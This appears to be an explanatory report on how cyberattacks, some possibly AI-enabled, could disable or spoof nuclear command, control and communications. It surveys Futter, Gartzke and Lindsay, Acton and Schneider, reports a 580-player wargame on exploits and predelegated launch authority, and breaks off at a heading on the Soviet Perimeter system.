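# AI, cyber operations and the vulnerability of nuclear command, control and communications

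## What nuclear command and control does, and how it could be hacked

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides how to respond, and sends launch orders to its nuclear forces or withholds them. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, report that many officials now call the American system the fourth leg of the nuclear triad, alongside land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Much of it runs on computers, so hackers could in principle interfere with it, and Cortino and Murphy list AI-enabled cyberattack among the newer threats it faces.

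The system matters because nuclear deterrence rests on assured retaliation, the ability to strike back with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. An attacker who expected to escape punishment would have less reason to hold back. Retaliation requires weapons that survive the attack. Missile submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that the US Congress ordered, judges the American ones highly survivable. But a submarine crew waits for an order, so someone with the authority to give one must still be alive, have some idea of what has happened, and have a link that works after nuclear explosions. Without these, a surviving submarine would not retaliate, so an attacker who could cut the link would gain much of what destroying the submarine would bring.

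Governments have prepared for this. The United States keeps airborne command posts in case those on the ground are destroyed. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also authorized military commanders in advance to launch under some conditions. The country rolled back this practice, called predelegation, at the end of the Cold War because it weakened civilian control.

### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

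The film *WarGames* (1983) brought worry about hackers into US policy. In it, a teenager breaks into a computer at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to The War Zone's *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen, and Vessey answered a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

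Fifteen months later, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, the *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*. The directive described telecommunications and computer systems as "highly susceptible" to interception and unauthorised access. It warned that foreign states already made wide use of the technology for exploiting these systems and that terrorists and criminals could use it too. It made the secretary of defence responsible for carrying out the policy and gave the director of the National Security Agency the power to examine government systems for weaknesses.

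The directive was mainly concerned with foreign intelligence services reading American secrets, not with the scenario in the film. Spying did come first. In 1986 a systems administrator, Clifford Stoll, discovered that a German hacker had entered US research and military computers in search of material on nuclear weapons and missile defence. The hacker turned out to be working for the KGB. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Futter 2016), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, dates the age of "cyber-nuclear espionage" from about this time.

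### From warning to launch

Land-based missiles fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines stationed closer would take about 15, according to *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018). Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track the missiles in mid-flight.

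Human analysts interpret the data and weigh it against the international situation. They treat a reported attack as a credible threat only if two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, both detect it, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Officers and officials then confer, and bring in the president only if the threat looks serious. Chambers and colleagues note that these checks have caught every past false missile warning before a president had to make a decision.

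The president joins the conference from a bunker under the White House or by secure telephone, accompanied by a military aide carrying the war plans. The head of Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, explains the options. According to Blair, in some high-threat situations this briefing may last as little as 30 seconds, and the president may then have six minutes or less to decide. Other advisers may miss the call, as has happened in exercises and real incidents. The president needs nobody's consent, though US policy keeps a human, not an automated system, in charge of the decision.

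An operations room in the Pentagon then takes seconds to check the president's identity against a code and a couple of minutes to transmit the order. The message is shorter than a tweet. It specifies the war plan and the starting time, and it carries one code that unlocks the weapons and another that must match a code in the crew's safe. Crews who find a match assume that the order came from the president, although the Pentagon and its alternate command centres, not the president, hold the codes. Crews of the Minuteman missiles, which sit in underground silos, then need a little over a minute to launch. As many as 400 of these missiles could be in the air within five minutes of the president's decision. Submarines would fire after about 15 minutes, while bombers would need about eight hours to come within range. The order cannot be reversed once it has gone out, as the Congressional Research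 Service (2024) notes, citing Blair.

In *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, Lewis subtracts the time needed to launch from the attacking missiles' flight time to find how long is left for detecting the attack, assessing it and deciding. He puts the launch time at two minutes for silo missiles and twelve for submarines. With a flight time of just under 30 minutes, that leaves at most 28 minutes for silo missiles and 18 for submarines. If the attack came from a submarine 15 minutes away, the same subtraction would leave 13 minutes for silo missiles.

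Launch on warning means launching after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. The option matters most for silo missiles, because bombers can take off and submarines at sea can hide. It also matters for NC3. Blair told the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that the United States adopted its fast procedure in the early 1960s to respond before incoming missiles destroyed its command and control. Chambers and colleagues accept that a president who feared NC3 was fragile might feel pressure to order strikes before it failed. Doubt about the communications, whatever its cause, therefore shortens the time leaders think they have.

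Specialists disagree over how far the United States depends on the option of launching under attack. Chambers and colleagues say that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on it, and that only a massive and apparently successful strike on US forces, which they think extremely unlikely, would create strong pressure to use it. Blair looked at military training and wrote that exercises still rehearse the rushed decision. He quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, as saying that the system in practice drove presidents towards launching under attack. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can build forces that allow it to wait and still rush to a decision when it has six minutes left and every officer is working through a checklist.

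### An old system on its way to becoming a digital one

NC3 consists of "what some estimate as 250" separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026); Cortino and Murphy write of more than 250 components. Different parts of the armed forces built these systems over decades for their own purposes, and the last significant upgrade came in the 1980s. Much of the equipment is so old that its reliability is in question. The Pentagon is therefore replacing warning satellites, communications satellites and command aircraft, among other things, and the Congressional Budget Office expects maintaining and modernising NC3 to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. The new communications will rely more on internet-like networks and digital services.

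The system's age gave it some protection against hacking. General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2013 that parts of it were hard-wired from point to point, which made it very difficult for an outsider to get in. Futter, who quotes him, writes that modernisation gives the armed forces more speed and processing power, but also more software, with more flaws and more ways for an intruder to get in. Congress has since required the Pentagon to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year.

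### Always and never

A nuclear command and control system must ensure that weapons always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never go off otherwise, whether by accident or through unauthorized use. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. Measures that help meet one demand often make the other harder to meet. For example, a code lock that stops a thief also stops a loyal crew that has lost contact with whoever holds the code. Sending an order over several channels makes it more likely to get through, but it also gives a forger more channels to try.

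Cyberattacks can defeat either demand, and Futter's RUSI paper classifies them by which one they defeat. Disabling attacks keep weapons, warning systems or communications from working properly. Enabling attacks cause a launch or an explosion. The same part of the system can be vulnerable to both. An intruder in the early-warning network might blind it, or might spoof it by feeding it false data so that operators see an attack that is not happening. An intruder between the president and the crews might block a real order or insert a false one. Blair discussed a proposal that the defence secretary should confirm any presidential order for the first use of nuclear weapons, and thought it would help against the growing danger of forged orders.

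Spoofing is harder to safeguard against because it can work without breaking any of the locks on the weapons. The president and the crews could all follow the procedure correctly and still start a war based on false data. Disabling attacks instead threaten assured retaliation, which suspicion alone may also weaken. Futter counts the belief that an enemy has compromised a system as part of the problem, whether or not the belief is true.

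### Futter's *Hacking the Bomb*

Futter's book *Hacking the Bomb* (2018) covers these questions, with one chapter on the theft of nuclear secrets and another on whether cyberattacks could lead to nuclear use or stop nuclear systems from working. His 2016 RUSI paper sets out much of the reasoning, and his slides of the same name as the book summarize its themes.

Futter argues that nuclear systems are vulnerable largely because the weapons must be ready to fire, which prevents them from being as secure as engineers could make them. Both the paper and the slides start from this problem, known as the always/never dilemma. The paper adds complexity as another source of vulnerability. Futter draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complicated systems under pressure will sometimes fail however carefully people run them, and he cites the false alarms that computer faults caused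 at NORAD. He then extends the argument from safety to security, citing the computer scientist Peter Neumann's remark that people can often deliberately cause what can happen by accident.

According to the slides, hackers can reach a system that has no internet connection, although people often claim otherwise. British officials had told Futter that their missile submarines were safe on patrol because they were not connected to the internet. He answered that people ashore design the boats and write their software, and that the boats come back to port for maintenance. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant had already reached computers cut off from outside networks.

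According to both texts, espionage is by far the biggest threat. The paper says a state may spy to learn what a rival is doing, to defend against its weapons, to copy them, or to prepare sabotage. Futter believes China copied the design of the American W88 warhead this way. The victim often cannot tell the motive, because intrusions with different aims look alike while they are under way. Beyond spying, Futter expects that states will mostly try to disable an enemy's forces, while terrorists will try to provoke a launch, probably indirectly, by corrupting the information leaders act on.

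Futter wrote in the paper that talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" was probably overblown, because Stuxnet had killed nobody, had done limited damage and had taken years of expert work (though AI may since have reduced the work needed). He concludes that a launch or explosion caused by hackers is the worst outcome and the least likely. Yet earlier in the same paper he writes of "a real growing likelihood" that hackers could initiate nuclear use, and he does not reconcile the two statements. The public evidence could hardly settle the matter. Kehler said he was confident that US systems had no significant vulnerability, but in another interview he conceded that "we don't know what we don't know". Bandyopadhyay (2021), in a *Book Review of "Hacking the Bomb"*, complains that so much is classified that Futter cannot verify some of the book's arguments. Futter's ranking is best read as an informed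 judgement from the years before 2018.

His case for restraint, which does not depend on the ranking, is that states that attack each other's nuclear systems set a precedent. The United States was ahead at the time, he argues in the slides, but its rivals would follow. He had in mind Stuxnet and the suspicion that American hackers had caused a run of failed North Korean missile tests. If the practice spread, no nuclear state could be sure of its ability to retaliate, a condition he calls "mutually unassured destruction". The paper proposes that nuclear-armed states agree not to target one another's nuclear command and control.

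Compliance would be hard to check. Futter himself notes in the slides that cyber capabilities lose their value once revealed, and that an equivalent of the verification used in older arms treaties is unlikely. A state that kept its promise could still appear to be breaking it if its spying looked like preparation for sabotage. Bandyopadhyay criticizes the book for recommending norms without a plan for them.

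Futter also recommends steps that a state can take alone. The paper suggests lower alert levels, though he expected fear of hacking to push governments towards keeping their forces ready to fire. Above all, he wants nuclear command systems kept "simple, separate and secure". Simplicity is hard to reconcile with a modernisation programme built on digital networks. Separation may be even harder to achieve. Analysts believe that China runs some of its nuclear and conventional forces through the same command system, and Futter thought US modernisation would probably produce a similar overlap, which strategists call entanglement.

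## The theory: how hacking could lead to nuclear war

Where nuclear and conventional forces share a command system, an intruder could accidentally damage the nuclear side. Much of the theory is about such mistakes. But the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, worry more about an intrusion that goes as planned and that the victim never notices.

### A secret advantage

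Nuclear weapons deter partly because states can show them off. A rival that knows how many missiles a country has still cannot count on stopping them all, and a single missile could destroy the rival's capital. The Soviet Union, secretive in most things, paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases.

An exploit, a capability that uses a flaw in a computer system, stops working once the target finds and repairs the flaw. Within weeks of Stuxnet's discovery, engineers patched the flaws it used. A state that had broken into an enemy's NC3 would therefore find it hard to use that access to make threats. Without any details, the enemy could not tell the threat from a bluff, but enough detail to convince the enemy would also show it what to fix. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, because the target cannot credibly promise to leave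 the flaw unrepaired in return for the information.

The theory treats war as a failure of bargaining. Fighting harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer. They can fail to reach it if they disagree about how a war would go. Visible nuclear arsenals leave little room for such disagreement, but a hidden exploit in one side's nuclear command system can create it, because only the other side knows about the exploit.

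Suppose two nuclear states, A and B, quarrel over a territory, and each raises the risk of war in the hope that the other will give way. Standing firm makes sense as long as the chance of war times the harm from war is smaller than the harm from giving way. Say nuclear war would do each side 100 units of harm, and losing the territory would do A one unit and B five, because B cares about it more. A should then give way once the risk of war passes 1 per cent, and B once it passes 5 per cent. If both sides know this, A concedes at the start and there is no crisis.

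Now suppose A secretly gains a way to disrupt B's launch orders and expects this to cut its own losses in a war to ten units. A can now tolerate a risk of 10 per cent. If B knew this, it would concede at the outset. But B stands firm because it still expects A to give up at 1 per cent, and A stands firm because it knows B will give up at 5 per cent. The risk therefore climbs to 5 per cent before B concedes. These numbers only illustrate the competition in risk-taking that Gartzke and Lindsay describe.

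B might grow suspicious when A went past 1 per cent without hesitating. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that nuclear states will come to suspect intruders in their systems and may even become more careful as a result, but they still expect states to underestimate the problem.

Much then depends on what B finds when it looks. The table simplifies their list of possible results.

| | A has not broken in | A has broken in |
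|---|---|---|
| B detects nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| B detects an intrusion and cannot remove it | A can bluff, or B may strike first | A can coerce B, or B may strike first |
| B detects an intrusion and removes it | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

B can find signs of an intruder who is not there, either because its detection system gives a false alarm or because A has planted them. If the intruder is real and B cannot remove the intruder, B may strike first, or it may compromise because it has learned that it is weaker than it thought. Any deal would be fragile, because B could go back on it after repairing the hacked system.

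Gartzke and Lindsay think the most dangerous pair is a strong state facing a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state can probably hack the weak one's nuclear command system, the weak state may well not notice, and its arsenal is small enough to tempt an attacker to try to destroy it. The United States and Russia are harder targets for each other, but Gartzke and Lindsay are not very optimistic about them either, because of an American Cold War programme called Canopy Wing. They know of it through documents obtained by an East German intelligence officer. The plans reportedly included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and sending false commands to Soviet aircraft and submarines.

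All this depends on A trusting its exploit. A leader who is told that an untested exploit will probably work has less reason to stand firm than one who is certain it will. Gartzke and Lindsay themselves describe the effect as a slight increase in a risk that is still minuscule.

### Kill switch or pause button

James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives reasons to doubt that a state could ever be so sure. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), he imagines a "kill switch" that would permanently shut down an enemy's command, control, communication and intelligence systems (C3I, his broader term for NC3). It would appeal to any state that plans for damage limitation, or reducing the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before launch and intercepting the rest. Acton calls the idea fanciful because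 the victim, given enough time, could find ways to launch without the electronics, and some states may have prepared such ways in advance.

He thinks the most an attacker could hope for is a "pause button" that delays retaliation. Real cyber weapons would probably do less, because nuclear states have several overlapping command systems and an attack would not affect them all equally. The attacker also has no good way to test the weapon beforehand.

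A pause could still help an attacker. It would leave more time for counterforce strikes, which aim to destroy nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, and a disorganised retaliation would be easier for missile defences to stop. Gartzke and Lindsay agree that disabling a command network achieves little without a follow-up strike, since the enemy would eventually recover. In both accounts, hackers could not eliminate assured retaliation by themselves.

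Acton, though, thinks the fear of such an attack matters more than whether it would succeed. He quotes two Chinese scholars who report that analysts in China are acutely aware that hackers might get into the country's nuclear command system. Russian experts disagree about the danger. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, wrote that isolation probably protects Russia's system from cyberattack, while another thought cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats.

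If a government expects to miss a well-hidden cyberattack, finding no sign of one cannot reassure it. It may also mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage, especially if the operators would otherwise be blamed. Acton adds that a government learns a missile warning was false when no missiles arrive, but no comparable event would show that a suspected intrusion never happened.

Precautions against hacking carry risks too. A state might remove the electronic locks on its weapons for fear that a hacker could use them to block an authorised launch. It might also delegate launch authority in advance to the many junior officers who can pass on an order without electronics. One of them might then mistake a local communications failure for an attack.

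### Conventional war and shared systems

Acton's best-known argument, in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), is that a conventional war could turn nuclear even if nobody aims at nuclear forces. The risk comes from dual-use systems, which serve both nuclear and conventional operations. American early-warning satellites, for example, watch for a nuclear attack and also alert the defences that shoot down conventional missiles. An enemy fighting a conventional war would therefore have good reason to attack the satellites.

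Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these "incidental attacks" and argues that they are becoming more likely and more serious. Non-nuclear weapons can reach more of the command system than they used to, and the United States relies more on dual-use equipment, as Russia and China probably do. The United States also reduced spare capacity after the Cold War to save money. All three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on command systems.

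Such attacks could cause inadvertent escalation, which results from actions that were not meant to escalate. Acton describes three routes. One is crisis instability, the pressure to use nuclear weapons first for fear of losing them. He thinks China and Russia are more prone to it because they already worry about an American first strike. In *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), Acton, Li and Zhao give the example of Russian warning radars that also track objects in space. The United States might attack the radars to protect its satellites, and Moscow might conclude that an attack on its missiles was coming. Moscow might then disperse its mobile missiles, make nuclear threats or, in extreme circumstances, fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten Washington into stopping.

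Acton's other two routes apply mainly to the United States, because it is more confident that its forces would survive. In the first, misinterpreted warning, Washington mistakes a conventional attack on its dual-use systems for preparation for a nuclear strike. Acton calls the second the damage-limitation window. American plans for limiting damage depend on finding mobile missiles, which requires a working command and intelligence system. If that system were under attack, leaders might feel they had to act before it failed, even if they did not expect a nuclear strike soon.

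Readers took the last point to mean that the United States could disarm Russia or China, and Acton later added a preface to deny it. He thinks damage limitation would almost certainly fail, but leaders might be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how badly it would work.

### Would a frightened state really strike first?

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, an Atlantic Council paper, reject the idea that a state would fire its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma because the government could also negotiate, surrender, hit back with conventional weapons, send its submarines to sea or hide its mobile missiles. They argue that a nuclear strike on a country that can retaliate would bring on the attack it was meant to prevent. A small strike meant to frighten the enemy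 would also fail, in their view, because it depends on the threat of more strikes, which a state with a vulnerable arsenal cannot make convincingly.

They also think entanglement may help to keep the peace. Weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads give an attacker more targets to destroy before it could feel safe, and leaders who believe Acton's theory may leave shared systems alone.

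Kroenig and Massa's historical evidence is weaker than their logic. They note that Soviet pilots fought nuclear-capable American bombers in the Korean War and that India used nuclear-capable aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999, yet no one used nuclear weapons. Both cases involved aircraft, not attacks on warning or command systems. The 1991 Gulf War is a closer match because the American-led coalition wrecked Iraq's command system. Saddam Hussein did not respond with his chemical weapons. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Kroenig and Massa concede that no comparable case involves a nuclear-armed state.

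In *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, a study for US Strategic Command, Bahney and Péczeli (2021) share only part of this scepticism. They too play down the danger from dual-capable weapons and from basing nuclear and conventional forces together, since the major powers have lived with both for decades. But they agree with Acton that shared command and control is the main risk. Governments would be tempted to attack it early in a crisis, because a cyberattack may be reversible, need not kill anyone and happens out of public view.

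Kroenig and Massa's argument makes a deliberate first strike look unlikely as long as leaders believe that holding back will keep them safe. The argument is weaker when a leader misinterprets a warning and thinks a nuclear attack is already on its way, because that leader no longer believes holding back is safe. It also doesn't rule out smaller steps, such as raising alert levels or predelegating authority. Kroenig and Massa accept that these steps could plausibly cause an accident, but they regard this as a side issue in the theory.

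The two papers also disagree about China. Kroenig and Massa saw little evidence that it was moving towards launch on warning, while Bahney and Péczeli, writing in the same year, thought it was. If Bahney and Péczeli were right, the danger is greater, because a country that plans to launch on warning has more to fear from losing its warning sensors.

### What is different about hacking

Bombs can start all three of Acton's routes. In his 2020 article he adds three errors that hacking makes more likely.

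A state that has been hacked might mistake spying for an attack. Working out what hostile code does can take longer than leaders have in a crisis, and even if the code only copies data, the flaw that let it in would also let in code that does damage. A state that correctly identifies the hack as espionage might still not be reassured, because the stolen data could show where its mobile missiles are hidden. Yet states have a defensive reason to spy on each other's nuclear forces, because they want to see whether the other side is preparing to launch.

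Malicious code might also spread from a conventional network to a nuclear one, even if the two are physically separated. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these are a possible point of contact between the networks.

Finally, the victim might blame the wrong country. China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to break into American nuclear systems, and in a crisis with one of them, American officials might not have time to find out whose code they had discovered. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, officials found hackers in military networks and assumed they were working for Iraq. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

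### An intrusion into a warning system

In a conventional war between Russia and NATO, American warning satellites could help defences in Europe to shoot down Russian missiles. Russian hackers might then break into the network that handles the satellites' data, with no nuclear purpose, only to let conventional missiles through. In a similar case that Acton describes in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Russia attacks the satellites themselves.

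American technicians find the intrusion but cannot tell what it is for. It is meant to help Russia's missiles in Europe, but as far as they know, it could be espionage or an attempt to blind the United States before a nuclear strike. The code might also have spread from some other military network, or it might be Chinese. The warning system has little spare capacity. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, wrote that the United States would soon depend on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack, with a handful of ground radars as backup. A former head of US Space Command had said that losing even one satellite might leave gaps in the coverage.

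American nuclear policy could add to the pressure. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review threatened to consider a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on command and warning systems. Acton thought this disproportionate, since such an attack would probably kill nobody. He also feared that the threat would leave a president to choose between backing down and starting a nuclear war. Russia's 2020 doctrine similarly threatens nuclear use if an enemy attacks the sites that make a nuclear response possible, according to Bahney and Péczeli.

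Washington would have good reasons to wait, since the radars would still be working and its submarines would still be at sea. It would be more likely to respond as Acton and colleagues describe, by attacking Russian anti-satellite weapons or issuing nuclear threats. But some of those weapons may be deep inside Russia, and because Moscow would know how limited its own aims were, it might see the strikes as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. If Moscow then dispersed its mobile missiles to protect them, the move would seem to confirm Washington's first fears.

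### The shape of the network

The harm such an intrusion could do depends partly on the network's layout. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that earlier work neglected this. She distinguishes networks that pass everything through a few large hubs from those that spread it over many small nodes with several routes between them. She then considers whether nuclear and conventional functions share the network, and identifies the kind of nuclear use each combination makes most likely.

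| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent use | Accidental use |
| Nuclear only | Deliberate use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

Deliberate nuclear use becomes more tempting when an attacker is sure of the result. If a network is purely nuclear and depends on a few hubs, the attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect the damage to spread, so it may risk a first strike. If conventional forces also use the hubs, an enemy may attack them to win a conventional battle, which could frighten the other side into using nuclear weapons, much as Acton describes. A dense, shared network is hard to bring down but too complicated for either side to predict what an intrusion will do.

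Nobody has yet tested the hypotheses in the table, but they complicate the advice from Futter and others to keep nuclear systems separate from conventional ones. On Schneider's account, separation makes a deliberate attack more tempting unless the state also pays for many nodes and routes. Bahney and Péczeli argue that the enemy also has to believe the systems are separate. If it attacked a purely nuclear system because it thought conventional forces also used it, the consequences could be worse than those of attacking a shared one.

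AI is relevant to the argument because of how states handle data. For most of the nuclear age, warning depended on a few satellites that seldom did conventional work as well. Schneider thinks that modern states collect data from so many sensors that losing one matters far less, and that machine learning can help to fill the gaps. But states have to pool the data to analyse it together, so they are building large processing centres on which both nuclear and conventional users increasingly depend.

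Schneider's view that sensors are plentiful is hard to reconcile with Acton's six satellites. She allows for an exception where only a few sensors can provide a particular warning, and for detecting missile launches, that exception may matter most.

### False data and lost trust

An attacker could try to disable one of these centres, but its communication links are hard to reach, and backup power and manual procedures would probably limit the damage. Schneider worries most about an intruder who leaves the centre running and corrupts its data. She thinks a successful attack on the few places from which leaders give launch orders would be more dangerous, but that such an attack is the least likely to succeed.

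A state planning a first strike would want to use spoofing to hide the attack from its victim. Stuxnet did something similar when it fed reassuring readings to the operators of Iran's centrifuges while it damaged the machines. It is harder to see what a state would gain by convincing a nuclear-armed enemy that missiles were on their way.

Software can compare reports from many sensors and discard any that disagree with the rest, so false data from a single sensor should be caught. This check could miss data altered at the centre where the reports are combined. Tampering there could also defeat the American rule that two different kinds of sensor must confirm an attack, if both reports passed through the same corrupted system before anyone compared them.

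Spoofing can also do harm when it is detected. Few operators understand how a complex algorithm reaches its conclusions, so if they discover that someone has tampered with a small part of the data, they may stop trusting all of it. Schneider expects the danger to be greatest when governments have already put forces on alert or predelegated authority because they feared hacking. Officers would then have little time and could not tell whether an error on the screen was a malfunction, spoofing or the start of a war.

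She calls a launch based on false data accidental use, although she defines an accident as involving no decision to use nuclear weapons. In this case, leaders would have decided to launch, and the devices that guard against accidents would not stop them.

People may be more careful than the theory assumes. Schneider cites past false alarms and a wargame with 580 players as evidence that people treat nuclear warnings with great caution, especially when they suspect hacking. That caution lowers the risk of launching by mistake, but leaders who distrust their warning system may also hesitate when the attack is real. An enemy who expected them to hesitate would have less to fear from striking first.

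## Wargames and surveys: restraint, launch on warning and automation

Theory gives reasons to expect both recklessness and caution from a government that fears hacking. Researchers have no set of past crises in which one nuclear state attacked another's NC3, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a wargame, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. It was played by 580 people in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories, Harvard, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 per cent of the players were American, more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, and roughly one in six claimed nuclear expertise.

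### A crisis over the Gray Region

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength, Other State, stirs up a revolt in a border province, the Gray Region, and declares the province its own. In the second, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen possible actions and explaining its aims, and each player then answered a survey. The exercise took about three hours.

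The organisers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams had an exploit that could stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons, some learned that Other State had such an exploit against them, some had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and some had neither. The briefings described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words: a high probability of success, an effect of unknown duration, and a fair chance of staying hidden for a while.

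Teams with only a vulnerability should have been the quickest to fire nuclear weapons if the fear of losing them makes states use them, and should have held back if uncertainty makes people careful. Schneider and colleagues considered a third possibility, close to Gartzke and Lindsay's theory, in which the danger comes from teams that have an exploit and trust it too much.

### Confidence was more dangerous than fear

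No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, and all of them had an exploit.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

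This counts against the "use it or lose it" prediction. Teams with only a vulnerability faced an enemy that was considering a nuclear strike and could probably stop them from retaliating, yet none fired first. In the second scenario, they were also the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert. No team cited fear of hacking in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

Among players on these teams, 60 per cent said after the first scenario that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use, and 48 per cent said so after the second. Comparing teams cannot confirm this effect, because the teams with neither an exploit nor a vulnerability did not use nuclear weapons either. The comparison shows only that the vulnerability did not lead any team to use them. Worryingly, some of the restraint came from players' doubt that they could launch at all. One explained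 that "we didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit". A government with that doubt is unlikely to start a nuclear war, but it is also no longer confident that it could retaliate.

Teams with an exploit were bolder. Many players saw the exploit as a mild option because it was covert and might never be traced to them. Yet the reason they gave most often for using it was to limit Other State's ability to launch, and they often combined it with bombing. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign in their plans. Twenty of them relied on the exploit alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four did not use it.

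Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, since players trusted the exploit more than they feared a vulnerability described in the same terms. But the briefing had told them the exploit would probably work, so a team that used it was only believing its intelligence officers. Stronger evidence of overconfidence is that just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario, although they had no information about whether such a weapon existed.

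The game also bears on Futter's proposal that nuclear states should agree to leave one another's command systems alone. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of teams that had only the exploit used it, and teams that had both the exploit and a vulnerability of their own used it about half as often. Mutual vulnerability seems to have held some of them back. By the second scenario, with an invasion under way, this restraint had disappeared. Several teams with both said their own vulnerability was a reason to attack first and buy time.

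### How far to trust the game

The exploit was deliberately extreme. Schneider and colleagues say a real one would be unlikely to work so well unless the target had a highly centralised system with very little backup. They reasoned that if even an exploit this strong had no effect on players, weaker ones could be ruled out too. That reasoning supports the finding about vulnerability, since a milder threat should frighten people less. It doesn't apply to the finding about exploits, because a less reliable one, such as Acton's "pause button", might not embolden anyone.

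If the organisers divided the teams evenly, each group had about 29, so 21 per cent is roughly six teams and 11 per cent roughly three. All nine were in groups with an exploit, which would very rarely happen by chance. But chance could easily produce a gap between six and three, so the game provides little evidence about whether being vulnerable makes the owner of an exploit more careful.

The game had no live opponent and ended when each team had written its plan, so no team faced an enemy who retaliated, bluffed or backed down. It could therefore show only one side of the contest that Gartzke and Lindsay describe. Players also knew exactly what the enemy's hackers could do, so the game did not test Acton's worry about misread intrusions.

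The two countries were equals, whereas Gartzke and Lindsay worry most about a strong state facing a weak one. In the survey, at least 40 per cent of respondents said they would have used cyber operations more against an unequal enemy, whether stronger or weaker. AI played no part in finding the exploit, carrying out the attack or advising the cabinet.

### Giving up control to protect retaliation

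Vulnerable teams did not fire first, but some predelegated launch authority or proposed to automate it so that retaliation would survive a cyberattack. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would have let lower commanders retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the team's NC3, and would have told Other State so. Under that order, hackers could have set off a nuclear war before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Schneider and colleagues write that many teams turned to such measures, but their evidence is quotations from plans and surveys, so it is hard to say how common the choice was.

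Delegating or automating launch authority makes some sense, because an exploit that cuts the link between leaders and their weapons achieves little if the weapons can be launched without that link. Announcing the change might also persuade the enemy that its exploit is useless. But the change lets more people, or a machine, start a nuclear war by mistake.

A state that doubts its communications can also plan to launch on warning, so that the order goes out while the links still work. Supporters add that an enemy might be more tempted to attack a country it expected to wait. Opponents answer that the warning may be false or forged. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial from the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, urges the nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation.

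Hacking strengthens both arguments, since it can cast doubt on communications and sensors. Much depends on whether an order could still reach the submarines after an attack. If it could, a president who wrongly waited could still retaliate, while one who launched on a false warning could not undo the launch. Spending on communications that survive an attack therefore weakens the case for launching on warning, even if hackers can compromise the sensors.

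### Perimeter and the proposal for an American dead hand

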